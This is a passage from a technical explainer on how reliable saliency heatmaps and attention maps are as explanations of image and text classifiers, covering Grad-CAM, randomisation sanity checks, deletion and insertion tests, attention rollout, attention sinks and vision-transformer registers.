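HiResCAM got a perfect score but made the opposite error, leaving out regions that could affect the network's output. Its heatmap was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was out of the network's reach. This happened because a cell in a deep layer depends on a much larger area of the image than the small square on which software draws it. The masked network used the top five rows of the grid, which cover the top 80 rows of pixels when drawn over the image. Through the earlier convolutions, those five rows depend on the top 170 rows of pixels, so an animal's legs at row 150 could change the network's score without being highlighted.

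HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to cells of the feature map, and neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM can show which pixels made a cell active. In a brain scan, a hot cell drawn over healthy tissue may be responding to the edge of a tumour some distance away. Such displacement could partly explain Akter and colleagues' finding that the hottest pixel usually missed the tumour, though nobody has tested that on their network.

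Enlarging the grid adds a smaller error. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, places each value at the centre of its cell and changes the value linearly between centres. If two neighbouring cells are each 16 pixels wide and have the values 1 and 0, the colour is at half strength on their border and reaches zero only at the centre of the second cell, so eight pixels of that cell appear warm. In the masked network, the five rows should end at pixel row 80, but HiResCAM's colour continues to row 88. A developer can avoid this by displaying the cells as plain squares, which look cruder but don't show detail that the method didn't compute.

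Interpolation cannot explain the heat that Grad-CAM put in the unseen strip, because the strip begins 90 pixel rows below the last row of cells that the network read, much too far for the colour to spread. Better weights would not make the maps less coarse. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* attributes maps that miss small or faint features to the averaging of gradients, but a grid of 14 by 14 cells also limits the detail of HiResCAM's maps, even though HiResCAM does not average gradients.

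### The cat, the dog and the airliner

Grad-CAM heatmaps can look right even when the network is badly wrong. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The noise was too slight for a person to notice and was chosen to make VGG-16 misclassify the picture. The network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such noise.

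That is a fair claim about finding objects. But the maps for the two animals show very little about the decision, because each reflects only its own class score. The probabilities imply that the score for "airliner" was about 37 points above the score for "tiger cat". If the cat's own score and gradients were unchanged, the cat map would have been the same whether the lead was one point or a thousand. Rescaling also removes any remaining sign that the map's original values were weak. A developer who saw only the cat map would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

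*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) also applies Grad-CAM to images altered to fool a classifier, but it interprets the maps more cautiously, using them only as a rough guide to location and not as evidence of cause. When an attack fails, the map for the attacker's chosen class still shows regions that support that class, even though the support was too weak for the classifier to choose it.

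The map for "airliner" is the relevant one, because that was the network's output. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues note that this map, like the one for the runner-up, "space shuttle", seems to highlight the background. Perhaps the noise made the network respond to the background as it would to sky. But the noise may equally have acted through the animals too, an effect the averaged gradients failed to capture. One could test this by restoring the original background pixels, leaving the noise on the animals, and checking whether the network still outputs "airliner".

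The maps for the animals and the airliner were different, but *CASE* (2025) found that many methods in this family produce almost identical maps for different classes, in which case choosing the right class would not help.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered the image but not the network. Someone who controls the network can also make it produce misleading Grad-CAM maps with almost no change in accuracy, as *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) and *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed.

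## How heatmaps are tested, and how Grad-CAM does

Draelos and Carin could measure Grad-CAM's errors because they studied networks where they could calculate every region's true contribution. For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct heatmap, so researchers use indirect tests. They scramble the network and check whether the heatmap changes, remove the highest-scored pixels and check whether the output falls, or compare the heatmap with regions that people have marked. A heatmap can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

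### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that shows what a network has learned should look different when the network has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) checks for this with two randomisation tests.

One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that produces the class scores and working down until no learned weights were left. After each step, the test recomputed the heatmap for the same image and compared it with the original. The largest network tested, Inception v3, classified ImageNet photographs and took 17 steps to randomize. Randomizing one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact gave similar results.

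Randomizing the network's weights changed both Grad-CAM heatmaps and plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the class score. The pictures from guided backpropagation barely changed, however much of the network was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

For the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because its labels had nothing to do with the pictures. If its heatmaps resemble those of a properly trained network, they cannot explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stayed the same would reveal nothing about the real diagnosis. They ran this test on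 small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed and broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed, but they still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

The test result can depend on how researchers compare two maps. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included the sign, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

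Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues judged that it passed, but its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed when similarity was measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). Grad-CAM's formula probably explains part of this similarity. Scrambling only the layers above the last convolutional one leaves the feature maps intact and changes only the weights Grad-CAM gives them. In the earlier example with fur at the top left and a floppy ear at the bottom right, both feature maps are zero in the other two corners. Those corners stay blank whatever the weights are, so the heatmaps before and after scrambling must match on half of the image.

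### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, using no neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps of the same photographs, and it closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. People would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges, so a viewer who sees them highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

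A small network shows how a heatmap can trace edges. Suppose a network slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies ReLU, and adds the results to get its score. Each pixel affects the filter's output at nine positions. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights at those positions where ReLU lets the output through. In a uniform area, such as clear sky, ReLU does the same thing at every position, so all the gradients are the same. Near an edge, ReLU lets the output through at some positions and blocks it at others, so the gradients differ from those around them. The edge therefore shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues derived this only for one layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

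Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace an outline, so this problem mainly affects methods that score individual pixels, along with Guided Grad-CAM.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one could both reasonably highlight it. We couldn't judge the method from that similarity.

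They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of what is visible. In one, each image combined two photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and acorn and one from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label depended only on the photograph from the first group. After training, a network was right about 77% of the time. In the examples shown, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation had passed. (Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM.)

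This result shows that guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. The result is less useful to a developer looking at an ordinary photograph of one bird, because if a random network would give nearly the same map, the map is no evidence about the trained network.

Test results also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scrambled three networks that find and name objects in photographs. They judged by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 sampled detections for each combination of network and method. With the detector EfficientDet-D0, all four methods got a high score of 7. With Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation got 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients got 5. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only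 at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same on that network. Faster R-CNN also produced checkerboard patterns, which raised the SSIM score even though they had moved across the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Part of their argument is about SSIM itself, which compares two maps patch by patch. For each patch, it multiplies a term for how close the two average values are by a term for how well the two patterns agree. The second term is

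$$\frac{2c+k}{v_1+v_2+k}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the two maps within the patch, $c$ is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and $k$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and $k$ of 0.001, the term is then about 0.01, compared with 1 for identical patches. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that gradient methods score so well.

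The argument also concerns the order of scrambling, which runs from the top down and so leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier on top of them can use the lake, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Regions with strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if a neuron with random weights receives two equally numerous groups of inputs, one with values ten times as large as the other, the group with smaller values has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger one.

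Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. A faithful heatmap should therefore hardly change, and a method could score better on the scrambling test only by becoming less faithful. They suggest that scrambling layers starting from the input end might behave differently, since it would destroy the strong activations where they first arise.

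They had noticed the problem because two kinds of test disagreed. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they scrambled the network's weights. It did better when they covered the highest-scored parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the prediction fell. Their main comparison did not include Grad-CAM. They still accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but recommend using the scrambling test only for a yes-or-no answer.

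A heatmap method can clearly pass the weight-scrambling test and still point to the wrong place. Grad-CAM's map in the earlier four-cell counterexample depends on the network's weights, so it would change if someone scrambled them, yet it highlighted only an ear that the network multiplied by zero. A method that fails the test on a given task is unsuitable for finding faults in that network.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

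Deletion and insertion tests come closer to faithfulness because they change the image and record how the network responds. In a deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores and removes them from the highest down, recording the probability of the predicted class as it goes. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The result in each case is the area under the curve of probabilities:

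$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 P(c\mid x_{-f})\,df\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 P(c\mid x_{+f})\,df$$

Here $c$ is the class, $x_{-f}$ is the image without the highest-scored fraction $f$ of its pixels, and $x_{+f}$ is the image with only that fraction restored. A faithful heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives its class a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in one heatmap's order brings the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area under the probability curve is 0.25. Another heatmap's order brings it to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.63. Both curves end at 0.1, but the first has a smaller area because its heatmap ranked the influential patch at the top.

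A network needs a value for every pixel, so a program that removes some pixels has to replace them with something. A photograph of a dog with black squares over its face is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "dog" falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the squares themselves. A blurred patch looks more natural, but it may leave some of the evidence in place.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a benchmark that tries to avoid the problem by retraining the network on images with their highest-scored pixels removed. Several heatmap methods did about as well on this benchmark as random rankings of the pixels. Retraining means the network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on, but it also produces a different network from the one the heatmap was meant to explain.

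A deletion score is also hard to interpret alone, because some networks lose confidence quickly no matter which pixels are removed. Researchers usually compare it with the score from removing pixels in random order.

### Grad-CAM against random order

Jia and colleagues made this comparison on the semiconductor wafer maps described earlier. They set removed pixels to zero, which is also the background value. For a ResNet with added attention modules, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.486, against 0.498 for random order. For a DenseNet, Grad-CAM did worse than random, at 0.544 against 0.508. For a small vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. It scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order.

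The ResNet's heatmaps had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for every type of defect, and the DenseNet's had one in a lower corner. The heatmaps' correlation with the position of the defects was close to zero, although both networks had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of about 90%. A viewer could miss how similar the maps are, because the wafer shows through the transparent colours and makes them look more varied.

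When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same transformer, the deletion score was 0.492, about the same as for random order, so the transformer was not the reason for rollout's better score. They also tried RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times to find which parts the network relies on. RISE scored 0.091 on the ResNet, which shows that the network did depend on some pixels more than others and that Grad-CAM had failed to rank them. However, RISE has an advantage on this test because it finds important pixels by much the same procedure as the test itself.

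Each wafer map was only 64 pixels wide, which probably made things harder for Grad-CAM. In Swin, another transformer in the study, the last layer's grid had only 2 by 2 cells, so a heatmap from that layer could do little more than highlight a quarter of the wafer.

Grad-CAM did far better on photographs of hand signs. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 signs and tested its heatmaps on 200 images, replacing removed pixels with blurred ones. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion, compared with 0.211 for random order, and 0.888 on insertion, compared with 0.605. Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps that fitted closely around the fingers, but it scored worse on both tests (0.110 and 0.774). The researchers think this is because the network used the whole hand and the sharper maps left out some of the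 evidence. Grad-CAM also passed a randomisation test, as its maps became almost uniform after the researchers scrambled the classifier and the last stage of the network.

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. Their result is good evidence that the network used the hand more than the lockers and whiteboards behind it. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, and a program that found hands without any access to the classifier might have beaten it too. The maps were less informative about mistakes. In five misclassified images, the maps for the correct and predicted signs both fell on the same hand and differed mainly in how widely they spread.

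Two of the same researchers helped run a similar test on plant diseases for *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), again using 200 images and blurred replacements. This time Grad-CAM did worse than random order on deletion (0.356 against 0.225) and only slightly better on insertion (0.932 against 0.902). The researchers explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. Random order probably does more damage because it scatters blurred pixels across the whole leaf.

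Mandal and colleagues therefore treat insertion as the more informative test for such images. Their explanation is plausible, but they give it after seeing the results. A random order also reaches 0.902, which leaves little room for any heatmap to do better. A fairer control for deletion might remove compact regions chosen at random, so that the random order and the heatmap's order damage the image in the same way.

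### How the replacement changes the verdict

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* varied what replaced the removed patches while keeping the network, images and heatmaps the same. The network was a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. The researchers replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. Their black and white values lay outside the range of any real scan in the test set. They also used attention masking, which prevents the transformer from using a patch, so no replacement is needed.

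| Study | Images and network | Replacement | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Wafer maps, ResNet | Zero | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Jia and colleagues | Wafer maps, DenseNet | Zero | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Ahmed and Syfullah | Hand signs, small convolutional network | Blur | 0.081 | 0.211 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Diseased plants, small convolutional network | Blur | 0.356 | 0.225 |
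| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Breast MRI, transformer | Black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Breast MRI, transformer | White | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Breast MRI, transformer | Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Breast MRI, transformer | Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 |

The scores in the table are deletion scores, so lower is better. They are comparable within a row but not between studies.

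With black patches, Grad-CAM barely differed from random order on the MRI scans, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, it did far better than random order. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the four versions, while the score for random order varied from 0.355 to 0.512. This is probably because black patches disrupt the network wherever they appear, so even a useless ranking lowers its confidence quickly. Someone who had tested only with black patches would have concluded that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were worthless on this network.

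Attention masking is the most principled of these options, but it works only for transformers. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with all four replacements (it scored 0.417 with attention masking), though its guarantee does not extend to this transformer.

The researchers also tested a version of Grad-CAM that averages its maps over the three diagnoses, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. It scored 0.475 with attention masking, not far from random, so most of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to have come from computing the map for one particular class. Attention rollout, which produces the same map whatever the class, scored 0.413, worse than ordinary Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version.

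Jia and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values can also reverse a ranking. When they blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on the ResNet became the best combination, at 0.559. A defect on a wafer is often a compact cluster of pixels, and blurring may rebuild part of it from its neighbours, which would penalise a heatmap for marking the defect precisely. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a specific combination of network, heatmap method and replacement, and that reports should name all three.

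### Comparing heatmaps with what people marked

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a marked region of the undamaged image. The usual measures are how often the hottest pixel falls inside the marked region (the pointing game), how much of the heat falls inside it, and how far the highlighted and marked areas overlap (intersection over union). Akter and colleagues cite earlier studies of medical images, which found that heatmap methods differed substantially from one another and agreed only to a limited extent with the disease that doctors had marked.

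Such scores can be poor measures even of overlap. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) proposes scoring heatmaps of lung CT scans by the fraction of the marked tumour they cover, but a heatmap that covered the entire scan would get a perfect score.

Panboonyuen's study used five networks trained on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients. It defines faithfulness as the fall in confidence after masking the highlighted region, and consistency as the overlap between maps from networks trained with different random starting points. It reports no values for either, and its findings about heatmaps come from looking at ten slices. The abstract describes Grad-CAM as less reliable on the vision transformer, but the results describe that network's maps as the most precise. On the DenseNet, which was right 88% of the time, the heatmaps often highlighted the edge of the image, and Panboonyuen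 suspects that the network used a shortcut. That is worth investigating, but Grad-CAM could also have highlighted the wrong place. Masking the edges and checking whether the predictions change would help distinguish these explanations.

Jia and colleagues measured both localisation and deletion on photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. Attention rollout on the vision transformer overlapped best with the marked defects, with an intersection over union of 0.244, but had the worst deletion score of the four combinations of method and network, 0.770. Grad-CAM on the ResNet had the best deletion score, 0.413, but an overlap of 0.133. Developers who chose an explanation method by how well it found the defects would have picked the one that did worst at identifying the pixels their network depended on. These results come from one training run per network.

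Akter and colleagues argue against treating localisation as faithfulness. They distinguish both from consistency, which means that the heatmap moves with the image when someone flips or crops it. A heatmap could consistently follow a shortcut through every flip, or overlap a tumour while missing other evidence that the network used. They recommend that researchers who train a network to improve one of these properties measure that property directly and report the others separately. They acknowledge that their own experiment is incomplete by this standard, because its extra training objective rewarded consistency, which they illustrate with examples but do not measure.

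Their results for individual tumour types show how much the measures can disagree. In the original network, Grad-CAM's hottest pixel hardly ever fell on a pituitary tumour, yet its deletion score was best for that class, at 0.07, compared with 0.69 for meningioma. The network may tend to answer "meningioma" when an image is damaged, because the insertion scores were 0.96 for meningiomas and 0.43 for pituitary tumours, so the probability of "meningioma" stayed high in both tests and the probability of "pituitary" stayed low. The low deletion score for pituitary tumours could also mean that the heatmaps were faithful and exposed a shortcut outside the tumour. Scores for each class with the pixels in random order would help to distinguish these explanations.

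Localisation is a much better test of faithfulness if the researcher knows which part of the image the network has to use. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, the baboon had no bearing on the label, so a network that had learned the task well had little reason to use it, and heat on the baboon would count against the heatmap. Researchers can get similar knowledge by planting a shortcut in the training data. A doctor's outline of a tumour shows where the disease is, but the network may have learned to recognise the diagnosis from something else.

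## What attention weights measure and why some tokens attract them

A transformer computes attention weights every time it processes an input, so an attention map takes almost no extra computation and needs no gradients. Although the weights are part of the network's computation, each one describes only how one head mixes tokens at one layer, so the weights alone don't show what the network relied on.

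### One attention head

In the standard design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), an attention head multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices. This gives three shorter lists of numbers, called the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with every key, and the better the match, the more of the matching token's value it adds:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

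$q_i$ is the query of the token being updated, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax function on the left turns the match scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The head outputs $o_i$, the weighted sum of the values.

Suppose a head is updating "you" in the comment "you are stupid", and the match scores for the three words are 0, 0 and 2.08. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and 8, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If all three scores were 0, or all three were -5, each weight would be a third. A weight therefore measures how well a token matches compared with the other tokens, but not whether it matches well.

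For a text of $n$ tokens, the weights form a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Each row sums to 1, but the columns don't have to, so one token can receive most of the weight in every row. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) defines a separate table for every head in every layer. BERT's 144 heads would produce 1.44 million weights for a comment of 100 tokens.

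After attention, the layer combines the outputs of its heads using another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's old embedding through a residual (or skip) connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

The head multiplies each token's weight by that token's value vector, but an attention map shows only the weights. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1. The first adds a vector of length 0.009 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.1, about eleven times as long, yet the map would highlight the first.

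Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both quantities in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT adds a classification token at the start of each text, whose final embedding a classifier normally uses, and separator tokens to mark where passages end. The separators received remarkably large weights, but their contributions were small, because their value vectors tended to be short exactly where the weights were high. The rank correlation between weight and length was -0.69 for separators and -0.06 for ordinary tokens. (The lengths include the effect of the matrix that combines the heads.)

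The same analysis found that common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and vector length. But the attention weights hardly depended on rarity, with a correlation of 0.06. An attention map of a toxic comment could therefore make words like "the" look more influential than they were.

Multiplying a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector measures what the token adds to the head's output better than the weight alone, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other out, and later layers may ignore some directions entirely. A token with a large product may therefore have little effect on the class score.

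### Turning many tables into one picture

To get one picture, developers select from these tables or combine them.

| Picture | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One head | This head matters to the answer | Everything the other heads do |
| Average over the heads of a layer | All heads matter equally | The patterns of specialised heads |
| The classification token's row in the last layer | Each token still represents its own word or patch | Mixing in earlier layers |
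| Attention rollout | Information moves between tokens in proportion to the weights | Value vectors, feed-forward networks and the class |
| Gradient-weighted attention | The class score is nearly linear in the weights | Evidence against the class, if the method removes negative gradients |

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide a strong pattern. If one of the twelve heads in a BERT layer gives "stupid" a weight of 0.96 and the others give it none, the average is 0.08. Choosing a single head avoids this, but a developer who looks through the maps from all 144 heads will probably find one that fits almost any suspicion.

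A layer's attention map doesn't show how earlier layers mixed the tokens. Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer transformer, "you" attends only to "stupid", and in the second layer, the classification token attends only to "you". For the classification token, the second layer's map gives "you" a weight of 1 and "stupid" a weight of 0, although the embedding at the position of "you" now contains information from "stupid".

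Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)}=\tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)}+\tfrac{1}{2}I,\qquad R=\hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$W^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights for layer $l$, averaged over its heads, $L$ is the number of layers, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, by which each token keeps its old embedding. The factors of one half make each row sum to 1 again. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, the matrix product multiplies the weights along each path between two tokens, then adds these products over all the paths.

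In the example, suppose the classification token draws only on itself in the first layer. Rollout then gives it a share of 0.5, and "you" and "stupid" 0.25 each. "Stupid" is visible again, but these shares are correct only if every token keeps exactly half of its old embedding. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the updated token keeps nearly all of its old content, but rollout still assigns 0.45 to the token that added almost nothing.

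To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the attention maps. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The first layer's raw weights had a correlation of 0.69, nearly as high as rollout's, probably because little information had mixed between tokens by then.

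In this task a single word, the subject, usually decides the answer. Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients instead for a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and found correlations of only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that rollout favours the first tokens in models that generate text from left to right, because every later token can draw on them.

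Gradient-weighted versions bring in the class score $s$. Eggen and colleagues describe one that multiplies each weight by its gradient, removes the negative gradients, and averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}W^{(l,h)}\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial W^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

Here $W^{(l,h)}$ is the table for head $h$ in layer $l$. The gradient partly corrects for value vectors. Raising a token's weight changes the head's output in proportion to the token's value vector, so a token whose value vector is close to zero gets a gradient close to zero. Unlike rollout, the map can also differ between "toxic" and "not toxic". But averaging over layers doesn't undo the mixing of tokens. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores and traces the result through the layers to give a class-specific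 map that accounts for mixing.

### Attention sinks in language models

In many language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention regardless of what it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this across almost all layers and heads of Llama-2 and named such tokens attention sinks. To test whether the meaning of the first tokens mattered, they had the model read a long book while it could draw on only 1,024 tokens at a time. When these were the most recent 1,024, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's predictions depended on having tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were made little difference.

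Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant, so the excess weight has to go somewhere. The first token is convenient for this because all later tokens can attend to it. This also explains why removing it did so much damage. If a sink has 0.9 of the weight, deleting it makes every other weight ten times as large. A sink might therefore appear highly important in a deletion test, even though its content made no difference to the answer.

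*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. It replaced softmax attention with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately so the weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. With softmax, sinks appeared during training even in small models.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help a model avoid mixing its tokens too much. If every head in every layer blended tokens, their embeddings would become harder to tell apart. The two explanations are compatible. Softmax prevents a head from giving every token a weight of zero, so a head that does nothing, and thereby avoids overmixing, must still put its weight somewhere.

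*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that sinks also occur in BERT, vision transformers and models that process both text and images. It defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. This definition is hard to apply to an attention map alone, because the map doesn't show how much information each token carries.

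### Bright patches in vision transformers

In vision transformers, the tokens that attract attention are often patches of plain background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied these tokens in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. About 2% of its patches had final embeddings roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information.

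Darcet and colleagues then tested what the long embeddings contained. A simple classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from the embedding of one ordinary patch, and 79.1% of the time from one long embedding. But the long embeddings were worse for predicting the patch's position in the image (22.8% against 41.7%) and for reconstructing its pixels. The researchers concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

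When a patch of sky lights up in the attention map of an aeroplane photograph, the token at that position may hold information about the aeroplane. A developer could easily misread the map as evidence that the network used the sky as a shortcut.

Some sinks store nothing useful. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so attending to them left the other tokens almost unchanged. Some sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Setting a sink's value vector to zero had little effect on the network's final embeddings if the vector was short, but a clear effect if it was of normal length. Both kinds look alike in an attention map, so a developer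 has to check the value vectors to tell them apart.

### Registers

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The network learns to use them during training and discards their outputs. When the researchers trained DINOv2 and two other networks with registers, the unusually long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became smooth. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts in DINOv2, though they used four.

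Classification accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The effect on a method that finds objects without labels was larger but uneven. On one collection of photographs, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

Adding registers this way requires retraining the network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They traced the long embeddings in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They then added an empty token to the input, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set those neurons to zero at every other token. The long embeddings moved from the image tokens to the new one. In DINOv2, the same procedure gave maps about as clean as those from trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, compared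 with 86.7% for a version trained with registers.

The researchers could also move the bright patches anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart. The location of a bright patch is therefore weak evidence about what the network found there. But the neurons were necessary, because silencing them without providing a new token cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) repeated much of Darcet and colleagues' work on more networks. They confirmed that registers clean the maps of the largest DINOv2 model, but found that small networks can have the problem too. A small version of OpenCLIP had at least as many unusually long embeddings as a much larger one, while the original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models had few or none. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's size whether it needs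 registers. They could test registers only on DINOv2, because none of the other networks they studied was available in a version trained with them.

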